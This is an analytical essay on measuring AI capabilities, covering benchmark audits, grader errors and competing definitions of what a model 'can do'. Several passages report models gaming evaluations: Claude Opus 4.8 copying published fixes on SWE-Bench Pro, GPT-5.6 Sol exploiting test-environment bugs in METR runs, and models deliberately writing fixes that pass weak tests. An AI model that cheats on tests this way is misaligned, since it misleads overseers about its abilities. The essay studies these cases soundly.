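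Budgets and tools also grow. The AES attack used about a billion output tokens, ten times the limit in AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview on simulated networks. Checking the results delays announcements further. The model took about a week on the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

### Claims that shrank

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated US bar exam. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) found that this percentile came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Compared with first-time candidates, the same answers put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Compared with people who passed, they put it at about the 48th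 overall and the 15th on the essays.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post. Searching the literature that well is useful, but it is a different ability from the one Weil had announced. The correction soon became outdated as evidence about AI's mathematical ability, because by July 2026, as Anthropic notes, researchers at Google had used Gemini to resolve several Erdős problems that really were open.

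Later evidence weakened some of the claims about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a leap in exploiting known software flaws, where the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, but weaker evidence of a leap in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits to look for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms. The security company AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

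If AISLE is right, older models were better than people had thought, and Mythos Preview was a smaller advance than it seemed. AISLE's result doesn't establish that the older models could have done the whole job, because recognising a flaw in a preselected piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program. Still, a new model can look like a bigger advance than it is when earlier tests have underrated the old ones.

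### Which searches get reported

The public record of abilities discovered after release is a poor sample, because companies announce when a model has broken a cipher or settled a conjecture but rarely announce failed attempts. Three announced successes could come from 30 searches with a 10% success rate, or from 3,000 with a 0.1% rate. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer, so we cannot use the list of successes to estimate how often a model's tests have missed something important.

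Reporting only the best of many results can also make luck look like hidden ability. Suppose a team tries 20 scaffolds on a benchmark of 50 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 40% with every one of them. If the results are independent, the best scaffold will typically score about 53%. If the team publishes only this result, it will appear to have found 13 percentage points of hidden ability, but the gain will vanish on new tasks.

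Luck of this kind can't explain the HAWK attack, because a program that recovers secret keys either works or doesn't. The model could produce the attack in that set-up, however many searches failed first. Nor can luck of this kind explain GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 0.02 to 0.71 on single attempts, which is far too large to be the best of a few noisy results. Selection is therefore a weak objection to the claim that a particular ability exists, though it is a good one to claims about how common hidden abilities are.

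Some successes also go unreported or are reported late. A criminal who finds a new use for a model has good reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic withheld the HAWK attack for weeks while it consulted the designers and the US government.

Companies sometimes publish failures. Anthropic reported that Claude solved nothing at two demanding hacking competitions in April 2025. At an easier one that June, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. A better approach is to choose all the targets in advance and report every result, as Fluri and colleagues did. Of 142 schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. Many of the rest may be unbreakable in practice, so those failures don't prove a lack of skill, but reporting them shows how often the models succeeded. On the 49 schemes that people had already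 broken, the models succeeded 65% to 86% of the time. When they failed, they had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before turning it into working code.

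## The view that the error can run either way: broken tasks, graders and cheating

Few benchmarks can check results as directly as running a program to see whether it recovers a secret key. Most depend on an answer key or a set of software tests, and a mistake in either can fail good work or pass bad work. Some researchers conclude that scores from immature evaluations are unreliable but not consistently too high or too low.

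Any poor instrument can err in either direction, so this view is informative only if its supporters can say when evaluations overestimate what AI systems can do and when they underestimate it. Several large audits now make that partly possible.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used benchmarks for AI agents and used what they learned to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it completed the task. A task lacks validity if it has a shortcut, which raises scores, or if it is impossible, which lowers them. A faulty grader can also raise or lower scores.

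Most items on the checklist are practical. They cover whether the tester clears out leftover data before the next task, whether the agent can get at the answers, and whether someone has proved each task is possible by writing a program that solves it. They also cover whether the grader accepts a right answer in different words, and whether an agent can pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. A further set covers whether developers disclose the flaws they could not fix and estimate how much those flaws matter.

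Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. For some of the faults they estimated the effect on scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success when a request is impossible | 38 points too high |
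| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can tamper with the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary too little to expose wrong code | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Lenient matching of answers, and an AI grader nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks only) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

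Most of the errors in this list are overestimates, but several of the figures are the most an agent could gain from a fault, which may be far more than any real agent gained. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, but an agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35%, so it didn't get all of those points. The OSWorld figure is also a maximum. Website changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so the score was 28 points too low only if the agent would have solved all 13.

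Wrongful passes are also easier to find than wrongful failures. A researcher can write an agent that does nothing and see whether it passes, but someone has to produce good work before they can check whether a grader rejects it.

### Why the direction depends on the model

Suppose a model really solves a share $a$ of the tasks. The grader rejects a share $r$ of correct solutions and accepts a share $w$ of wrong ones. The expected score, $S$, and its error are then

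$$S = a(1-r) + (1-a)w, \qquad S - a = (1-a)w - ar$$

A weak model produces mostly wrong solutions, so it gains from lenient grading and loses little from strict grading. A strong model is in the opposite position. The score is right on average only when $a = w/(r+w)$.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, audited the graders of SWE-Bench Pro and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If those are the shares of wrong and correct solutions that the graders misjudge, and they apply equally to every model, the scores come out as follows:

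| Tasks the model really solves | Expected score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5 too high |
| 24% | 24% | None |
| 50% | 42% | 8 too low |
| 80% | 62% | 18 too low |
| 100% | 75% | 25 too low |

The same faults make a benchmark overestimate weak models and underestimate strong ones, so its error can change direction as models improve. They also make progress look slower than it is. With these rates, the score rises by only 0.67 points for each point of real improvement.

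Graders' rates of wrongful passes and wrongful failures differ between models, and researchers rarely know both. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) has grader error rates for individual agents on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and even there it can only use simulation to bound the rate of wrongful failures.

### SWE-bench Verified: strict tests and leaked fixes

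Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model sees the report and the code, and writes a fix. The grader runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation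 details that a correct fix need not share. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function under a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model found them hard. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full benchmark of 500. If they really were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest score a model could get without cheating was 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

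GPT-5.2 still passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description never clearly asks for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks.

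Those 31 passes add about 6 points to the score, but they may not make it too high. A working fix should pass whatever its function is called. If GPT-5.2 could have written a working fix without help, memory supplied only the missing name, and the leak cancelled out the grader's error. An equally able model without that memory would have failed. The leak therefore distorts comparisons between models more than the score itself, which fits OpenAI's conclusion that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

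OpenAI's audit could hardly have found tests that are too lenient, because it looked at tasks models tended to fail. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such tests by asking models to write fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Rajan counts a fix as wrong if it behaves differently from the original on any of a set of probe inputs. On inputs that the report describes, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 21.8%.

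These attackers were trying to write wrong fixes and had seen part of the real one, and the tasks came from just two projects. The rates therefore measure how loose the tests are, not how often a model that is trying to help gets credit for a bad fix. Estimates of how often that happens vary widely. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found agents passing without a correct fix on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. In Rajan's check of DeepSWE, AI reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing solutions wrong. TestJack, another audit that Rajan describes, refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passes on five benchmarks by using new tests for requirements that a solution might have missed.

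If the 31 surprising passes are among the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 could have lowered a top model's score by about 10 points. Wrongful passes on 5% of tasks would raise it by at most half that much, so the score would still be too low. If the rate of wrongful passes were anything like TestJack's, the score would be far too high.

### SWE-Bench Pro: how a score can rise on broken tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers per task independently reviewed the same 286 and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

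Three of the four kinds of fault in the audit mostly lower scores: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, and descriptions that are misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The fourth kind, tests that check too little of the requested feature, raises scores because an incomplete fix can pass.

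Meanwhile the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored above 73%, even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

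Weak tests explain only part of this. The agents judged them the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. A model that passed all of those would still need roughly 26 to 36 passes on tasks with other faults. It could get some of these by guessing what the project's developers would have done, since it may be able to infer an unspecified name or format from the surrounding code. "Broken" also includes tasks that are unfair but possible to pass.

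A model can also look up the answer. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding company Cursor, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful ones, the model had found the published fix instead of working it out. When Jain blocked the routes to those fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but the largest drop it published was for its own model.

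Cheating inflates a score by much less than its frequency suggests. Opus 4.8 looked up the answer on about 400 of the tasks it passed, but it passed only about 100 fewer tasks when it could no longer do so. It could therefore solve perhaps three-quarters of those 400 by itself. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. An unnamed frontier model copied the published solution on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them after the researchers blocked access to the site.

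Looking things up can still distort measured progress. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points without it, so more than half of the apparent advance came from looking things up. Most of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro appears to be real, though. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% even with lookups blocked, more than three times the best model's score of 23.3% at the start of those eight months.

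These faults affected some models more than others. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, run in OpenAI's Codex, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. When the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

### What a repair of SWE-Bench Pro changed

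Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Most of the team is at Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark. They checked rewritten instructions by having a second engineer solve the task from the new text alone. They classified 403 of these 480 repaired or discarded tasks as having faults that make correct solutions fail, and 56 as having faults that make a task too easy. The other 21 fit neither group. The count of faults suggests that the old scores were too low.

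Counting changed verdicts instead suggests that evaluations overestimate what AI systems can do. Dan and colleagues describe another repaired benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers blocked leaks and compared one model's results before and after. After the repair, 186 of the model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes. This result is compatible with the count of faulty tasks, because a fault affects the score only when it changes a verdict. A grading script may need fixing on hundreds of tasks but have affected only a few dozen runs, while a single way to reach the published answers can affect any task in the benchmark.

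Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. Some of the gain over older scores clearly comes from the repairs. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that every earlier set-up had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

A score of 99.4% can be at most 0.6 points too low, so any large error that remains must make the score too high. One likely source is memorisation, since the published fixes are older than the models, which may have memorised them. The other is weak tests. The engineers discarded tasks whose tests they found too weak, but chose not to write new tests. Rajan sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and found that the tests for 23 of them still passed a deliberately wrong solution. The repair mainly removed errors that lowered scores, so the remaining errors tend to raise them.

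### FrontierMath: wrong answers in the key

The direction is much clearer on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, where errors lowered the scores. Each problem requires one exact answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version and raised the share of problems with fatal errors to 42%. Scores on the corrected version were higher across the board, and the ranking of models was similar.

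A wrong answer key nearly always lowers scores on a test like this. Correct solutions are marked wrong, and incorrect ones almost never match the key, because the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Weak models' scores barely fall, because those models solve few problems correctly.

The errors also misled people about how far models could go. Epoch AI had earlier pooled all its runs of every model it had tested and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. But if 42% of the problems were faulty, only 58% were sound. The 57% and 58% figures may be close by coincidence, since those models probably missed some sound problems and a few errors may not have changed the answer. Even so, errors in the answer key explain at least part of the models' apparent limit.

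Scores for the same model before and after the correction are harder to find. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on other people's leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. It also reports that a Google system rose from 48% to about 75.6%, but that comparison isn't fair because the first run had no limit on computation.

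The changes to the test allow a rough check on the GPT-5.5 figures. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, but two were public and not normally scored, so 35.4% is 17 out of 48. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the correction fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which leaves about 41 for scoring. If GPT-5.5 kept its 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported 72.5% is therefore about the highest score the correction alone could produce. Either the model had been right on practically every problem with a faulty answer key, or luck and different settings contributed. The second score has an error margin of about 7 points, so luck alone could account for a fair amount of the increase.

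Epoch AI's early human reviews had suggested errors in about 5% of problems, according to Digital Applied. The AI-assisted review found eight times as many. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports 15 faulty tasks and 20 with shortcuts in CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and says they would have been hard to find before agents approached the top score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) likewise observes that many flaws only become apparent once more capable models are tested. For example, a wrong answer key can have no effect for years if no person or model gets the right answer.

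### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

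| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are a fair guide to the ones that are gone |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Getting past the grader is as good as doing the task |

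If the model had not cheated, each of those runs would have either succeeded or failed, so the first and last rules give rough lower and upper limits on the horizon it would have had, leaving aside statistical error and any cheating that METR missed. The middle rule is the least informative of the three, because dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

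METR's cautious standard rule may be right for an employer, since a faked result is useless however able the model is. But it probably underestimates capability, because it combines what the model can do with what it tends to do. The effect can be large. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro if Jain had counted every lookup as a failure, but it scored 73% when he prevented lookups. METR's longest tasks are much harder, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed a much larger share of them if it had been unable to cheat. The only way to find out is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

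Better elicitation can make this problem worse. METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, and Jain saw more attempts to cheat when he told the model to keep working without stopping. A tester who tries to avoid an underestimate by pushing a model harder may get more cheating, and so an overestimate.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

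### A finding or a refusal to estimate

Saying that the error can run either way can be informative when somebody has audited the benchmark, because a tester can check what determines the direction. For example, an exact-answer test with a faulty answer key will understate what strong models can do, while a coding test with weak checks and access to the published fixes will overstate the ability of models that are good at finding those fixes. Someone who knows the benchmark's faults, the model's rough level and what it could access during the test can often predict whether the score is too high or too low before seeing a corrected one.

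For a benchmark that nobody has audited, saying that the error can run either way is mostly an admission that we don't know which way it runs. People can easily mistake this for the claim that the errors average out, which nothing in these cases supports. Benchmarks built in the same way share the same faults, as the two SWE-bench audits found, so averaging many of them can leave the error intact.

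Auditors also tend to find the kind of error they look for. OpenAI examined tasks that a model had trouble with and found graders that were too strict, while Jain and Rajan examined passes, or tried to produce undeserved ones, and found graders that were too lenient. Auditors would have to sample both a model's passes and its failures to estimate the net error. Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate, as it did in the 100-task example.

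## What counts as having a capability

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, though all came from the same set of runs. People can agree about what happened in every run of a test and still disagree about what the model can do, because "can do" might mean that the model has done the task once, that it does the task most of the time, or that it would do the task with better tools. So part of the dispute about whether scores are too high or too low is about what "can do" means.

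### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. Most English speakers stumble over a sentence like "The parcel that the courier that the shop hired dropped has broken", although it follows the same rules as "The parcel that the courier dropped has broken". They can work it out with pencil and paper, so in Chomsky's terms they know the grammar but have run out of memory. What people say and understand is evidence of their competence, not the competence itself.

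Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines, mainly in image recognition, and borrows methods from research on infants and animals. Babies drop toys without seeming to expect them to fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised, so they seem to know more about gravity than their clumsy handling of toys suggests. Fair tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unable to produce English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than his failure to speak.

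Firestone advises giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or fitting the task to each of them. For example, some image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they label patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other differences remain, such as in learning to judge whether two shapes are the same. In a 2018 experiment by Kim, Ricci and Serre, nine image-recognition networks of the time could barely learn to do this. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

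The distinction between competence and performance works well when we have an independent description of the competence, such as a grammar for a language. Nobody has a comparable description of the ability to attack a company network. Without one, people who claim a model has this ability can blame every failure on some performance limit, so no test result could prove them wrong.

It is also hard to say when help stops removing an obstacle and starts supplying the missing knowledge. A pencil helps an English speaker show what they already know about English. A phrase book lets a tourist order dinner in Mandarin without knowing the language. A tester who builds an elaborate scaffold for an AI system has to decide whether it is more like the pencil or the phrase book.

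### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability for language models, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition. A model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" to do it. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. "Tried" does not imply intention on the model's part.

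One way to check whether a model has a capability is to change the input. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. But a model could also answer 57 without adding, either because it was instructed to answer 57 to everything or because it picked a random number between 50 and 60. The first model would still answer 57 after 23 was changed to 24, and the second would probably give a different answer when the question was reworded.

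On this account, a tester evaluates a model by writing many versions of the task, running them under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts, and discarding the outputs that were not attempts. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions.

This means that refusals don't count as failures, so a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech usually keeps the ability to write it. A fair comparison of two models uses the best prompt for each, even if the prompts differ. An agent that exploits the grader is probably not attempting the intended task, so a tester would discard the run. METR discarded such runs to get the middle of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs, and the huge uncertainty in that estimate is an extreme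 case.

Harding and Sharadin also allow abilities that exist only in one setting. They imagine a man who has memorised which vases are genuine Ming. He can't detect forgeries in general, but if an auctioneer only ever shows him vases he has already seen, he can do that job. By the same reasoning, a score inflated by leaked answers would be accurate for a job made up entirely of leaked questions, though few jobs are like that.

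The definition has trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose that, after training, no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem, which is an old one. A man with a severe phobia might easily pick up a spider if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that a newer family of theories, which tre
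 an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, has some of the same problems.

The check is also hard to apply to long tasks in practice. It requires the output to stay the same after an irrelevant change, but an agent that writes a program will write a different one each time, even from identical instructions, so the tester has to judge which differences matter. Agents' results also vary so much between identical runs that it could take many runs to distinguish the effect of a change from chance.

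### Judging models by human standards

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. They describe two mistakes that lead people to underrate language models. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability.

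A test can require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also measured which sentence the models gave a higher probability. Models often did better by the second method, because a model can follow the rules of grammar without being good at answering questions about grammar. Unequal preparation can also make models look less capable. In one comparison, people beat models at sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

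A model may also have too little computation to answer correctly. Geiping and colleagues built a model that refines its answer internally before writing anything. On a fill-in-the-blank question, it ranked the wrong word higher after a few rounds of refinement and the right word higher after more.

The oddest cause is interference inside the model from memorised examples, since memorisation usually inflates scores. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but for a while the examples it had memorised still interfered with its answers to new problems and lowered its score.

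The second mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a success because the model didn't achieve it the way a person would. A model with a general method for addition can add, however strange the method, whereas a model that looks up sums in a memorised table can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Cameron Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related complaint that critics compare machines with an inflated picture of what people can do.

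Millière and Rathkopf's account is least helpful when people disagree about whether a demand is extra. In one kind of puzzle, a model sees one string of letters change into another and has to make the matching change to a new string. Models do well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues reply that the scrambled version requires counting, which language models do badly unless they can run code.

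*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a method that could test part of this. It compares a model's unaided performance with its performance when given correct intermediate results, and again when given false ones. If the models could solve the scrambled puzzles when given the letters' positions, that would show that counting was the obstacle, but not whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy. Deciding what counts as part of an ability is even harder when the ability is broad. Keeping notes and following instructions are part of a software engineer's job, so if an agent fails because it lost its notes, it is hard to call the cause irrelevant.

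### What a success or a failure proves

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) suggests borrowing a model from educational testing that separates two kinds of misleading result. The slip rate, $s$, is the chance that a test-taker who has the necessary skills fails anyway. The guess rate, $g$, is the chance that one without the skills passes. It follows that each result multiplies the odds that the model has the skills by

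$$\frac{1-s}{g}\ \text{ after a pass}, \qquad \frac{s}{1-g}\ \text{ after a failure}$$

With invented but plausible rates, the effects are very different:

| Test | Slip rate | Guess rate | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a secret key, with basic tools | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 |
| Coding task with unreliable tests | 30% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
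| Multiple choice with four options | 10% | 25% | 3.6 | 0.13 |

People who think scores are too low often say that a success proves a model has an ability, while a failure proves only that one attempt failed. This is right for the first test, because no model recovers a secret key by accident, and a capable one could easily fail without the right tools. On the multiple-choice question, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A pass raises the odds that the model has the ability less than fourfold, because a quarter of guesses are correct, while a failure cuts those odds by a factor of more than seven.

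A single failure may also have a trivial cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the software may have misread the answer. Many failures are stronger evidence, but only about the set-up in which they occurred. If an agent fails all of 100 independent attempts, its success rate in that set-up is probably below 3%. (With no successes in $n$ attempts, the upper 95% limit is about $3/n$.) But if the agent never had a debugger, repeating the attempts doesn't show how well it would do with one.

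### When a score is a lower bound

Suppose an agent solves 40% of a benchmark with 1 million tokens per task and 50% with 10 million, the most the test allows. If the score was still rising at that limit, as it was in AISI's hacking tests, 50% is a lower bound on what the agent would score in the same set-up with more tokens, but we can't infer from it how much higher the score would go.

A flat curve doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's performance either, since the model might do better with a different set-up. On the buffer overflow test, GPT-4 Turbo gained far more from Naptime's tools than from extra attempts with Meta's prompt.

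A tester can always try harder to raise a score, but the score is a lower bound on what the model can do only if every pass is genuine. Lenient graders and leaked answers add passes that the model didn't earn. In the 100-task example, a tester who repaired the graders and raised the token budget but missed the leaked answers got a score 15 points too high.

Luck can also push a score above the model's true success rate. Fresh tasks and more runs remove most of this error, but they don't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Even a score without these errors is a lower bound only on the model's best performance, and it can be far above the share of the model's work that an employer could use.

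### One success in 50 attempts

Suppose a security expert builds a scaffold for breaking into a particular kind of server. A model using it succeeds in one of 50 attempts. With a plain scaffold, the same model fails 50 times out of 50. The transcripts show that the success didn't result from a leaked answer or a grading mistake. Can the model break into the server?

Published definitions disagree on whether an agent that succeeds in one of 50 runs has a capability. On Harding and Sharadin's account it normally doesn't, because a 2% success rate isn't reliable, although they note that even one success may be a concern if the ability is harmful. The answer could also depend on why the other runs failed. If the agent refused to start in 40 of the 50 runs, it succeeded in one of ten real attempts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires only that average performance be clearly above a baseline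 and remain so under small changes of wording. If the baseline is zero, a steady 2% could qualify. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) has one threshold for tasks that are practically impossible for a model and another for tasks it solves reliably, and a task with a 2% success rate would fall somewhere in between.

For an attacker, a model can do a task even if it rarely succeeds, provided that the attacker can get hold of the scaffold and failed attempts don't raise an alarm. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 150 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, and at $10 each they cost $1,500. The attacker will also know at once when an attempt works.

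But one success in 50 attempts gives a poor estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to about 11%. At the low end, 150 attempts would have only a 7% chance of producing at least one success. The single success proves that a break-in is possible in this set-up, but it is much less useful for judging how worried the server's owner should be.

Suppose a company wants to use the same agent to test its clients' servers. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each attempt, the company will spend an average of 25 hours checking for every success, which makes the agent useless for most purposes. But if a program can check the attempts, the company can rerun the agent as easily as the attacker can. The agent's usefulness therefore depends more on what the user loses with each failed attempt than on whether the user is a criminal or an employer.

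A scientist studying the model wants to know where the success came from, and the results so far provide little evidence about that. If the true success rate were 2% both with and without the scaffold, the model would still fail all 50 attempts without it 36% of the time. It would take about 150 failures in a row without the scaffold to show that the success rate without it is probably below 2%.

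If the scaffold matters, the scientist can put other models in it. They can also tell the agent where the server's weakness is and see whether it succeeds, or train the model briefly on similar tasks. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new one, but they think that if very little training is enough, the original probably had the ability already. They would also count a model with a sufficiently complex scaffold as a new model, so the ability to break in might belong to the combination and not to the model alone. Some behaviour seems to depend on the surrounding software. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to verify their answers had little effect on whether they did, but giving them a verification tool changed their behaviour substantially.

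### What remains once the target is fixed

Much of the disagreement about this agent disappears when people say how many attempts they are allowing. Someone who says it can break in within 150 attempts and someone who says it can't do the job on the first attempt are both right. Another 500 runs would give a usable estimate of its success rate. If 10 succeeded, the interval would narrow to roughly 1% to 4%.

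The remaining disagreements are about facts, and some are large. Two people may both care about the model's best performance but disagree about how many of its passes on a public benchmark came from memory. In principle, they can settle that with new questions and careful audits.

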